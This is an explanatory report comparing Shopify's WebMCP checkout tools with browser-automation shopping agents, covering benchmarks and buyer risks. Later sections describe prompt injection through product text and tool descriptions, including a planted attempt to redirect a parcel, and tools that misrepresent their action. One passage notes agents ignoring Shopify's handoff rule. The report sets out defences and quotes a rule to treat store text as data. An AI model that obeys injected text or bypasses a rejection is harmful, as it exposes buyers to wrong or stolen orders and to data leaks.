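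A partnership agreement therefore does not guarantee that an agent can access a company's site, because the company's bot defences may not recognise it. A Shopify store's bot protection could also keep an agent from reaching Shopify's checkout tools by blocking it before the checkout page loads. Meta, Walmart, the payment company Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, according to ClawBeat.

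Later in October, Walmart announced "Agent Profiles", which let customers have agents shop for them, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). A customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a spending limit. Walmart keeps the agent's purchases separate from the customer's personal orders. Shop has a similar setting that allows purchases without approval within a weekly, monthly or total budget.

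## How calling the tools compares with reading and clicking the page

An agent can get through the checkout without a store's tools by using browser automation (reading the page and simulating clicks and typing). In most tests so far, agents that called tools were several times faster and cheaper than agents that clicked. The evidence that tools are also more reliable is weaker.

### Changing the delivery method by clicking

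In the earlier order for the $48.00 item, suppose the page has standard delivery selected and the buyer asks for express. An agent using browser automation would do roughly this:

1. It captures the page as a picture, as text or as both.
2. The AI model finds the express option in the capture.
3. The agent clicks the option.
4. It waits while the store recalculates the order.
5. It captures the page again, and the model checks that express is selected and the total is $65.84.

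The agent needs at least five steps. If the delivery options are further down the page, it also has to scroll and capture the page again before it can click.

One call to update_checkout changes the delivery option and returns the new total, though a careful agent calls get_checkout first. The store takes the same time to recalculate the order whether the agent calls the tool or clicks the page. For a change this small, most of the saving comes from the model reading a short record instead of a whole page.

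The difference is larger for an address. A clicking agent may fill in the email address and seven address fields from the earlier example one at a time, while update_checkout takes them all at once. Some agents reduce the gap by sending several clicks and keystrokes together. The agent that Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* could send up to 16 inputs before taking another screenshot. Sending inputs together is riskier on a form that changes as the agent fills it in. For instance, if choosing a country adds a field, the rest of the address could end up in the wrong boxes.

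Screenshots are only one way to capture a page. Many agents also read the Document Object Model (DOM), which is the browser's record of everything on the page, or the accessibility tree, a simpler outline that browsers build for screen readers. In an invented example, the outline of the delivery options might look like this:

```
group "Delivery method"
  radio "Standard, $6.00" [checked] [ref=e41]
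  radio "Express, $14.00" [ref=e42]
```

The agent can click e42 without working out where the option is on the screen. Microsoft's Playwright MCP operates a browser this way, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025). *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) lists Playwright MCP's functions, which include browser_snapshot, browser_click and browser_wait_for. A clicking agent may therefore also call tools, but those tools can operate any page, whereas update_checkout works only on a Shopify checkout.

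Whether agents do better with screenshots or with the page's structure depends on the site and the agent. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) turned screenshots off because adding them to the accessibility tree had lowered their agent's scores in earlier experiments. In nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), agents with only screenshots failed all 15 attempts to list an appointment studio's services, while agents that could read the page's structure passed all 12 of theirs.

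### Shopify's checkout benchmark

Shopify compared the two methods at the checkout, with 60 attempts for each:

| | WebMCP | Browser automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 10.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Cost | 58% lower | |
| Successful attempts | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

WebMCP was about 2.7 times as fast as reading and clicking the page, saving 17 seconds per attempt. If clicking through a checkout costs 10 cents in AI usage, a 58% saving reduces that to 4.2 cents.

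Shopify links to an article on X about the benchmark, but beside these figures it does not name the models, the test shops or the task, or define a successful attempt. These details could change the result considerably. An attempt might begin with an empty form or with a Shop Pay login that fills in most of it. Success might mean placing an order or only getting the checkout ready for one. The type of clicking agent also matters. In nekuda's test, the median cost of a task ranged from 2 cents for one screenshot agent to almost 11 cents for another, so a company could make its tools look much better by comparing them with an expensive agent.

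The success counts are weak evidence that the tools are more reliable. If the two methods were equally reliable and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance that all four failures among the 120 attempts fell on the same method. This figure comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts (two-sided p of about 0.12). Researchers usually want a figure below 5%. Two more failures for browser automation would have lowered it to about 3%.

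The tools succeeded in all 60 attempts, but they could still fail in some checkouts. If their true failure rate were 5%, they would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 60. At that rate, a merchant with 1,000 agent orders a month would have about 50 failed checkouts. Browser automation failed in 6.7% of Shopify's attempts, but with a sample this small, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

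These calculations probably overstate how informative the sample is, because the attempts may not have been independent. If Shopify ran the same purchase repeatedly in a few shops, one pop-up could have caused all four failures.

The speed advantage is more convincing, even though Shopify gives no range for the times. A 17-second gap over 60 attempts is unlikely to be luck unless the times varied enormously, and other researchers have found similar or larger gaps. The ratio between the two times depends on the model, because a model that reasons at length before every click will make browser automation look slower.

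### Other tests of tools against clicking

nekuda's WindTunnel is the closest public comparison to Shopify's. It covers 49 tasks on eight websites, including an event site, a booking system and a small shop, for a total of 2,352 runs. The WebMCP agents succeeded in about 97% of their attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for the clicking agents, depending on how they read the page. They were also three to four times as fast and cost between a third and an eleventh as much.

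The advantage grew with the length of the task, because a clicking agent reads the page again at every step. WebMCP was 3.2 times as fast on tasks with one or two steps and 8.5 times as fast on tasks with eight to 15. One of the longer tasks was to register two people for a workshop. A GPT agent using WebMCP took 10 seconds and cost about 1 cent, while one using screenshots took 47 seconds and cost 10 cents. Both succeeded all six times.

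nekuda has an interest in these results, since it makes a shopping extension and maintains a directory of sites with WebMCP tools. However, it publishes the results of every task, and one of them is very bad for WebMCP. The task was to buy a black T-shirt in size L through a guest checkout, the only task in which the agent had to complete a purchase from a shop. The WebMCP agents failed all 21 attempts, while the clicking agents succeeded in 14 of 27. This single task accounts for 21 of WebMCP's 25 failures in the whole benchmark.

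The results page does not explain why the WebMCP set-ups failed. All five did, typically within 12 to 23 seconds, so the most likely cause is that the shop's tools could not complete a checkout. The shop ran on Medusa, not Shopify, so this is not evidence against Shopify's complete_checkout tool. But GPT with screenshots bought the shirt in all six attempts, at 28 cents per attempt, so an agent limited to tools can fail at a checkout that an agent with a mouse can finish.

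nekuda's definition of success was also generous here. The automatic check only looked for one order in the shop's database, so it would have passed an agent that bought the wrong size.

Steiner and colleagues at the University of Mannheim tested shopping more thoroughly, but with tools on a server instead of in the browser. They built four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest graphics card or checking out. Some agents clicked through the pages using the accessibility tree, while others called each shop's tools through MCP. Across all tasks and models, the clicking agents took 291 seconds on average and the MCP agents took 62. The clicking agents completed 57% of the tasks and the MCP agents completed 62%.

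Fifteen of the tasks involved filling a cart or checking out, and on these the result depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Clicking: tasks completed | MCP: tasks completed | Clicking: time | MCP: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 79 s | 13 s |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 395 s | 88 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 153 s | 160 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 189 s | 40 s |

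In total, the clicking agents completed 46 of 60 and the MCP agents 49, a difference too small to show which group did better. The tools did not always save time either. GPT-5 mini was slightly slower with them and used almost twice as much text. This may be partly because agents had to search for the product identifiers the tools required before adding anything to a cart. An agent using Checkout WebMCP avoids that search because the items are already in the order at a Shopify checkout. All four models date from 2025, so newer agents may run at quite different speeds.

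Two studies compared clicking with text commands in desktop software. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of 343 tasks by clicking and 67.2% with commands and scripts, but clicking took 622 seconds per task, compared with 141 for commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that click and agents that use commands on the same 440 tasks in 18 applications. The best clicking agent completed 59.1%, and the best agent with ready-made commands completed 48.2%.

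Zhou and colleagues then added missing commands, and the second figure rose to 69.3%. They used the benchmark's own checks to guide the additions, so the improvement might be smaller on new tasks. Even so, the experiment suggests that tools often do worse because they don't cover something the agent needs, which may also be what happened with the T-shirt.

According to *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026), earlier research consistently shows that agents with APIs, with or without a browser, do better than agents with only a browser. Newer results are more mixed. Tools usually save time but improve the success rate only when they cover the whole task.

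### Will better models close the gap?

If clicking agents fail because models misread pages, better models should fix the problem without any work by the store. Benchmark results so far support this. In the original study of OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent later reached 38.1%, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). By September 2026, *cua-speedrun* (2026) reported that agents had overtaken people on many standard benchmarks of this kind.

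Aggarwal and Welleck tested the argument more directly. They gave the same model the same operations in two forms, as buttons on a screen and as functions to call, in four kinds of task. The scores, out of 100, were never more than four points apart:

| Task | Functions | Buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a place in a 3D building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
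| Marking an object in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

None of these tasks resembles a checkout, and the researchers designed the screens themselves, whereas a real store can have pop-ups and crowded menus. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that clicking is inherently less accurate. Aggarwal and Welleck expect capable agents to do equally well with either method, though they say efficiency may differ.

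Speed and cost are harder to fix with better models, because even an agent that never misses a button has to capture the page, click, wait and look again. *cua-speedrun* identifies speed and cost as a key barrier to wider use of these agents, even though they now do very well on the tasks.

Shopify accepts that the models will improve, but argues that people shouldn't need a frontier model, one of the most capable and usually most expensive models, just to browse the web. It suggests that a small model might be enough if the tools are clear.

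Stagehand (2026), a browser automation framework, ranks models by how well they operate websites. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate at 90.6%, while GPT-5.4 mini, the fastest, scored 38.1%. A buyer who wants an agent to click through pages reliably therefore still needs a strong model.

There is less evidence that small models do well with tools. In the Mannheim study, GPT-5 mini completed 10 of 15 shopping tasks with tools and eight without them, while the full GPT-5 completed 14 with the same tools. The small model had to find the right product and choose the right calls. A checkout demands less, since the buyer has already chosen the items and the messages in the checkout object point to what is missing. A small model could plausibly do well there, but Shopify would need to publish results from one to show this.

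In nekuda's test, the median task with a GPT model cost half a cent through WebMCP and 3.8 cents with screenshots. A buyer spending $65.84 would hardly notice the difference, but a company whose agent places a million orders would save about $33,000 at that rate. The buyer is more likely to notice the 17 seconds, particularly when watching the agent fill in a form they could have completed faster themselves. The delay hardly matters if the agent works in the background.

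### Sites that offer no tools

Browser automation works on sites that have done nothing to support agents. Microsoft tested an agent on 300 tasks across 136 widely used live websites. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed 86.67% of the tasks, as judged by another AI model. An agent that can only call WebMCP tools can't attempt a task on a site without them. A buyer who wants one agent for every shop therefore needs an agent that can read and click pages, even if Shopify's tools improve.

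Agents can sometimes make their own tools. *WALT* (2025) describes a system that explores a website in advance, finds functions such as search, and turns them into tools an agent can call later. This takes time for each site, and bot checks or frequent changes to the page can defeat it. The system can also only make tools for the functions it finds. According to *The Tool Illusion* (2026), WALT averaged eight tools per site on one benchmark, while another framework had 437. Too few tools can leave out something the agent needs, but a very long list gives the model more descriptions to choose between.

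Combining the two methods is more practical. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that agents use structured calls where these are adequate and use the screen otherwise. In nekuda's T-shirt task, an agent that switched to clicking after the tools failed might have completed the purchase.

At Shopify's checkout, this advice conflicts with Shopify's own rules. If the page has no checkout tools, Shopify wants the agent to hand the page to the buyer, and if a tool rejects a request, the agent must not use the page's controls to get around the rejection. The second rule makes sense, because the rejection may be meant to ensure that the buyer consents in person. The first has a bigger drawback, because an agent that could have typed an address into an ordinary form must wait for the buyer, who may have gone to do something else. Agents that ignore the first rule will often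 look more capable to their users, so Shopify may find it hard to get developers to follow it.

### Can a tool drift from the page?

A store with tools has two ways to do the same thing, and a developer may change one and forget the other. Pipeline Mag's *WebMCP's Second Interface* (2026), an article the magazine labels as AI-generated, gives an example in which an engineer moves an eligibility check into the code that runs when someone clicks a button. The button still works, but the tool's description still describes the action as always safe, and nothing on the page shows that the description is now wrong.

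Shopify's design prevents much of this, because its cart tools use the same functions that apps use, and update_checkout runs the checkout's own validation. The engineer in the example would cause a problem only by putting the check in the button instead of in the shared code behind it. Shopify also maintains the checkout and its tools, so it can test them together, whereas a small shop might pay one developer to build its tools and another to redesign its pages.

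But shared validation only checks whether a value is acceptable, not whether the tool offers every choice on the page. If Shopify added an option to leave parcels with a neighbour and forgot to include it in the tool, every update would still pass validation, and the agent would never mention the option. A merchant might also put a notice on the page that isn't in the checkout object, such as "Orders placed today ship on Monday". An agent that clicks through the page could read the notice, but one that relied on the tools would miss it.

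It is unclear how often the tools drift from the page. Pipeline Mag reported in September that nobody had published a rate. Shopify could measure one by making the same change through the page and through update_checkout, then comparing the options and totals. It could repeat this test each time it updates the checkout.

An agent could also do a simpler check itself by capturing the page once before asking for the buyer's approval, then comparing the visible total and delivery choice with the result of get_checkout. This would lose a little of the speed advantage, but the agent might notice a difference before the buyer pays. Shopify's rules allow this, since they do not require agents to stop reading the page.

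## How a purchase can go wrong and what protects the buyer

Shopify's checkout tests whether an order is valid, but a valid order can still be wrong. It may go to the buyer's old flat or cost more than the buyer agreed to, or text written by someone else may have misled the agent. Shopify requires agents to ask buyers to read the order before approving it. Buyers can catch many of these errors that way, but other errors are hard to see on the page.

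### Wrong addresses and other honest mistakes

Suppose the buyer in the earlier example moved to 18 Cedar Street last month, but the agent still has the old address and sends it through update_checkout. The checkout accepts it because the address exists and the store delivers there. The checkout could reject a four-digit postcode, but it can't check where the buyer now lives.

An agent can make the same kind of mistake with delivery options. If the buyer wants a parcel by Friday and standard delivery arrives on Thursday, an agent that picks express wastes $8, even though the order is valid. The agent can't change the items at the checkout, so a wrong size or quantity usually comes from the cart and stays in the order unless someone notices.

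After the purchase, the buyer may still notice a mistake in the order from the confirmation email, which the Universal Commerce Protocol requires the business to send. But if the agent entered the buyer's email address and mistyped it, the confirmation could go to a stranger instead. An agent should therefore read the email address back to the buyer along with the delivery address.

None of the checkout tools can undo an order. The cancel_checkout tool, which is available to agents on a server, only stops a checkout still in progress. In the browser, the storefront's manage_orders tool can take the buyer to the order history to check an order's status. To cancel an order or change its address, the buyer generally has to contact the merchant, preferably before the parcel ships.

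### When the order changes after the buyer approves it

The buyer and the agent work on the same checkout, so either can change it while the other is busy. Suppose the agent presents the order at $65.84 and the buyer types "yes", then accidentally selects their office from the saved addresses on the page. If the agent calls complete_checkout, the parcel may go to the office. The office is in the same town, so the total is still $65.84, and an agent that compared only the totals would miss the change.

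A careful agent keeps a copy of the order the buyer approved. Just before calling complete_checkout, it calls get_checkout and compares the items, address, delivery option, payment method and total with that copy. If anything differs, it asks the buyer again. The order can still change between the two calls, perhaps for a fraction of a second.

Only the store can close that gap. The storefront's update_cart tool refuses a change if the agent's copy of the cart is out of date. It is unclear whether complete_checkout has a similar safeguard. A developer could find out on a test store by reading the checkout, changing the delivery option by hand and then placing the order with complete_checkout.

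A store could model a stronger check on AP2, the payment authorization protocol that Google built. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires each signed payment authorization to contain a reference to its checkout, so a thief can't use the authorization from one purchase to pay for an unrelated one. To guard against changes within a purchase, the store could similarly give each version of the order its own reference and accept only the version the buyer approved.

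### Prompt injection through product and store text

Prompt injection is text planted to make an agent that reads it follow someone else's instructions. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), who works on Chrome's security team, calls it the primary new threat to all browsers with agents. Parker notes that the text can come from a malicious site, another company's content in a frame, or a user review.

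The attack is possible because a language model receives the buyer's request and the store's text as one sequence, in which nothing reliably separates instructions from information. Chrome for Developers describes two ways hostile instructions can arrive through WebMCP. A site can hide them in a tool's name, description or inputs, or a legitimate tool can return them in its results.

Shopify writes the descriptions of its own tools, so at its stores malicious instructions are more likely to reach an agent through the tools' results. The search_catalog tool returns products, articles and pages, and ask_business may pass on an answer from the store's own service. An honest merchant could unknowingly copy a tampered-with product description from a supplier.

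An attacker might want the agent to choose a more expensive product or reveal information about the buyer. At the checkout, the agent can't add items or enter a new card, which rules out some of the worst outcomes. But it can change the delivery address, so an attacker might try to redirect a parcel the buyer is about to pay for. The buyer's best protection is to see the full address before approving the order.

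Shopify tells developers to treat merchant and third-party text in tool responses "as data, not instructions". An agent may learn from a description that a jacket runs small, for example, but the description should have no influence on where the jacket goes. The difficulty is getting a model to obey this rule every time. Chrome for Developers warns that developers can't guarantee safety inside the model itself, and recommends several defences around it:

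| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text | The agent's software puts tool results between special markers, or encodes them, and tells the model to treat them as data | An attacker may guess the markers, and encoding makes the text about 33% longer |
| A length limit | The agent rejects very long results | An honest result may also be too long |
| A list of allowed sites | The agent can use only the sites that the task needs | The hostile text may be on one of those sites |
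| A classifier | A separate program scans the page, tool descriptions and results for attacks | It may miss an attack it does not recognise |
| A critic | A second model compares the planned tool call with the buyer's request | It can't judge details that the buyer never gave |
| Confirmation | The buyer approves the action | The buyer may approve without reading |

The critic is particularly useful at a checkout. It typically sees the buyer's request and the planned call but not the store's text, so text that misled the first model can't directly mislead the critic. If the buyer asked for delivery to Cedar Street and the agent is about to send a different address, the critic can stop the call. It is less useful if the buyer only said "send it to my place".

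In separate guidance for websites, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends at most 1,500 characters for each tool result. A checkout object for several items, with two or three delivery options each, could easily be longer. An agent that strictly limits result length might reject the reply from complete_checkout after the store has accepted the order. The agent should then look for a receipt on the page before trying again.

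Sites can add untrustedContentHint to a tool that returns text from customers or other outside sources, so that agents treat the result with more caution. It is unclear whether Shopify's tools set this hint, but Shopify's warning covers tool responses in general, so an agent should be cautious even without the hint.

Security researchers have repeatedly misled agents that use the most advanced models, and Chrome for Developers reports that attacks on the web are becoming more common. It advises developers to test their own agents and suggests tools such as Promptfoo and Anthropic's Petri. A good checkout test would repeat the same purchases with and without planted text, then count the orders whose item, address or delivery option changed and the legitimate purchases that the defences blocked. A defence that stops 99% of attacks would still let through 100 of every 10,000, so the buyer's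 approval would remain important.

AP2 is designed on the more pessimistic assumption that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and that any model or agent is a potential attacker. That is a good reason to require proof of the buyer's approval. Shopify's complete_checkout appears to rely on the agent to report that approval instead.

### Tools that do something other than what they promise

A dishonest site could deceive an agent without hiding instructions in its text. For example, it could register a tool with the description "Calculate delivery" whose code starts a subscription. WebMCP has no way to check that a tool's code matches its description. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides from Microsoft, includes this risk and adds that a site could blame the agent for the result.

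The risk is smaller at a Shopify checkout because Shopify writes the tools there, and a merchant can't simply replace update_checkout with its own version. On the storefront, though, merchants can add JavaScript to their themes, so a dishonest one could register extra tools alongside Shopify's.

A fake shop could also copy the names and descriptions of Shopify's tools. Checking a tool's origin doesn't prove that Shopify wrote it, because stores on Shopify can have their own web addresses. An agent can call get_ucp_profile to find out which platform operates a store, but a fake shop could presumably return a false profile.

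Tool hints can also be false, because the site writes them along with the descriptions and the code. Chrome for Developers tells agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or readOnlyHint clearly indicates otherwise. This default is sensible when a site carelessly omits that information, but it doesn't protect buyers from a dishonest site that labels a tool read-only when it isn't.

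An approval screen that the shop does not control gives better protection. PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026) describes agent support for PayPal merchants that keeps payment approval and authentication inside PayPal's interface. If a tool described as calculating delivery tried to take a payment there, the buyer should see an unexpected approval request. At a Shopify checkout, a Shop Pay login or a bank challenge can have a similar effect, but a buyer who has already logged in may see neither.

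### What the agent's provider learns about the buyer

The checkout object contains the buyer's name, email address, phone number, delivery address and purchases. It may also contain a personal customs code. Most AI models run on their provider's servers, so when the agent calls get_checkout, these details usually go to those servers. The provider's privacy terms determine how long it keeps the details and whether it uses them for anything else.

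An address that the buyer types into the page can still reach the agent, because get_checkout, which Shopify recommends calling after a handoff, returns it. To keep the address private, the buyer would have to finish the purchase without the agent or use an agent whose model runs on their own computer. Shopify leaves card numbers out of the tools' results.

Browser automation exposes much of the same information, since a screenshot of the checkout also shows the buyer's name and address. The screenshot may also capture unrelated things, such as a message notification. The tools give the model a more predictable set of details, but get_checkout takes no inputs, so an agent that needs only the delivery price can't request just that. The agent's software could remove the phone number and customs code before passing the result to the model, and add them back when it sends an update.

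The tools also don't need the buyer's password, which avoids the problem of stored login details that Amazon raised about Muse.

An agent can also give a site more personal data than it needs. The WebMCP group's *security privacy questionnaire* says that the standard exposes no personal data by itself, but a malicious tool can request more than it needs. For instance, a tool that estimates a delivery date might ask for a date of birth and phone number when it needs only a postcode. A person might find this odd and leave the form, but an agent that already has the details may fill them in to be helpful. The risk is greater because, as Huang notes, some agents have access to a person's browsing history and even payment information. Chrome for Developers recommends sending personal details only when the tool strictly requires them, and a critic can enforce this before the call.

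A site should also be careful about which other sites it exposes its tools to, even tools that only read information. Access to get_checkout alone would reveal where the buyer lives.

### Security in the WebMCP draft

The WebMCP specification was slow to cover these risks. Di Maio pointed out on a W3C mailing list that the security and privacy section of the 27 February 2026 draft was empty except for a comment linking to a separate document. Developers could already switch on an early preview of WebMCP in Chrome.

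The group then asked outside experts to review the design. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of a 20 August meeting, records that the privacy reviewers had not yet responded. Security specialists had discussed WebMCP twice in July, and one had drafted a threat model, which lists who might attack a system and how. Shopify's storefront tools were live before the August meeting, and its checkout tools followed five weeks after it.

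Farolino told the meeting that security was one of the biggest obstacles in the reviews. Some reviewers were confusing WebMCP with other features, and the group was trying to explain why WebMCP's threats differ from MCP's.

By September, the draft included requestUserInteraction(), a function that lets a tool ask for the user's input while it is running, according to Chrome for Developers. A store could use such a function to get an answer from the buyer before placing an order. However, a dishonest site could leave it out, and the browser would have to stop the agent from answering for the buyer.

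### Which risks change when an agent stops clicking

Chrome for Developers stresses that malicious content also threatens agents that don't use WebMCP. The tools reduce some risks, but they also introduce a few:

| Risk | With tools instead of clicking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the wrong control | Lower | The agent names the detail it wants to change |
| Putting part of an address in the wrong box | Lower | Each part has a named field |
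| Using an old or mistaken address | About the same | The tool accepts any valid address |
| Acting on an outdated order | About the same | Both a screenshot and a checkout object can become outdated |
| Prompt injection in store text | Similar, perhaps lower | The agent may read less of the page, but it still reads text from the store |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's description | New | An agent that only clicks doesn't read these descriptions |
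| A tool that misrepresents its action | New form of an old risk | A button can mislead too, but the tool's code is out of sight |
| Accidentally deleting details by leaving them out | Mostly new | update_checkout replaces details, while typing in one field leaves the others alone |

An agent that also looks at the page before asking the buyer for approval may spot a suspicious charge that a tool leaves out.

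The success rates in Shopify's benchmark are weak evidence about these risks. Depending on how Shopify defined success, an agent could send a parcel to the buyer's old address and still count as having completed the checkout. A test for mistaken orders would have to compare each order with what the buyer wanted.

### Who answers for a mistaken order

Shopify says the merchant "always remains the merchant of record", so the merchant is the buyer's first contact for a refund. This role doesn't determine who should bear the cost.

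If the store charged more than the total it showed, the merchant has a clear reason to correct the charge and may raise the fault with Shopify. If the agent chose the wrong address and the merchant sent the right goods there, the merchant did what the order required. The buyer may then have a complaint against the agent's maker, and the result would depend on the maker's terms and local law.

Ordinary consumer rights can make it less important who was at fault. In the European Union, buyers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether they or their agent picked the wrong colour. They may have to pay for the return, and the right doesn't cover some goods, such as custom-made items.

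A dispute through the card issuer is less certain to succeed. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, but a charge isn't unauthorized if the person who made it had the cardholder's authority. A buyer who asked an agent to buy a coat may struggle to argue that buying one in the wrong size was unauthorized. The argument is stronger if the agent bought something after the buyer said no, or if an attacker caused the purchase. A merchant who can't see the buyer's conversation with the agent can't easily tell these cases apart.

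The store's records may not show that a purchase went wrong. At the August meeting, Weiss wanted sites to find out whether users had achieved their goals and which agents those users had. With that information, a merchant could notice that one agent's orders are returned unusually often and report the problem to the agent's maker. Web Bot Auth could identify some agents, but the merchant would still have to match the signed requests to its orders and returns.
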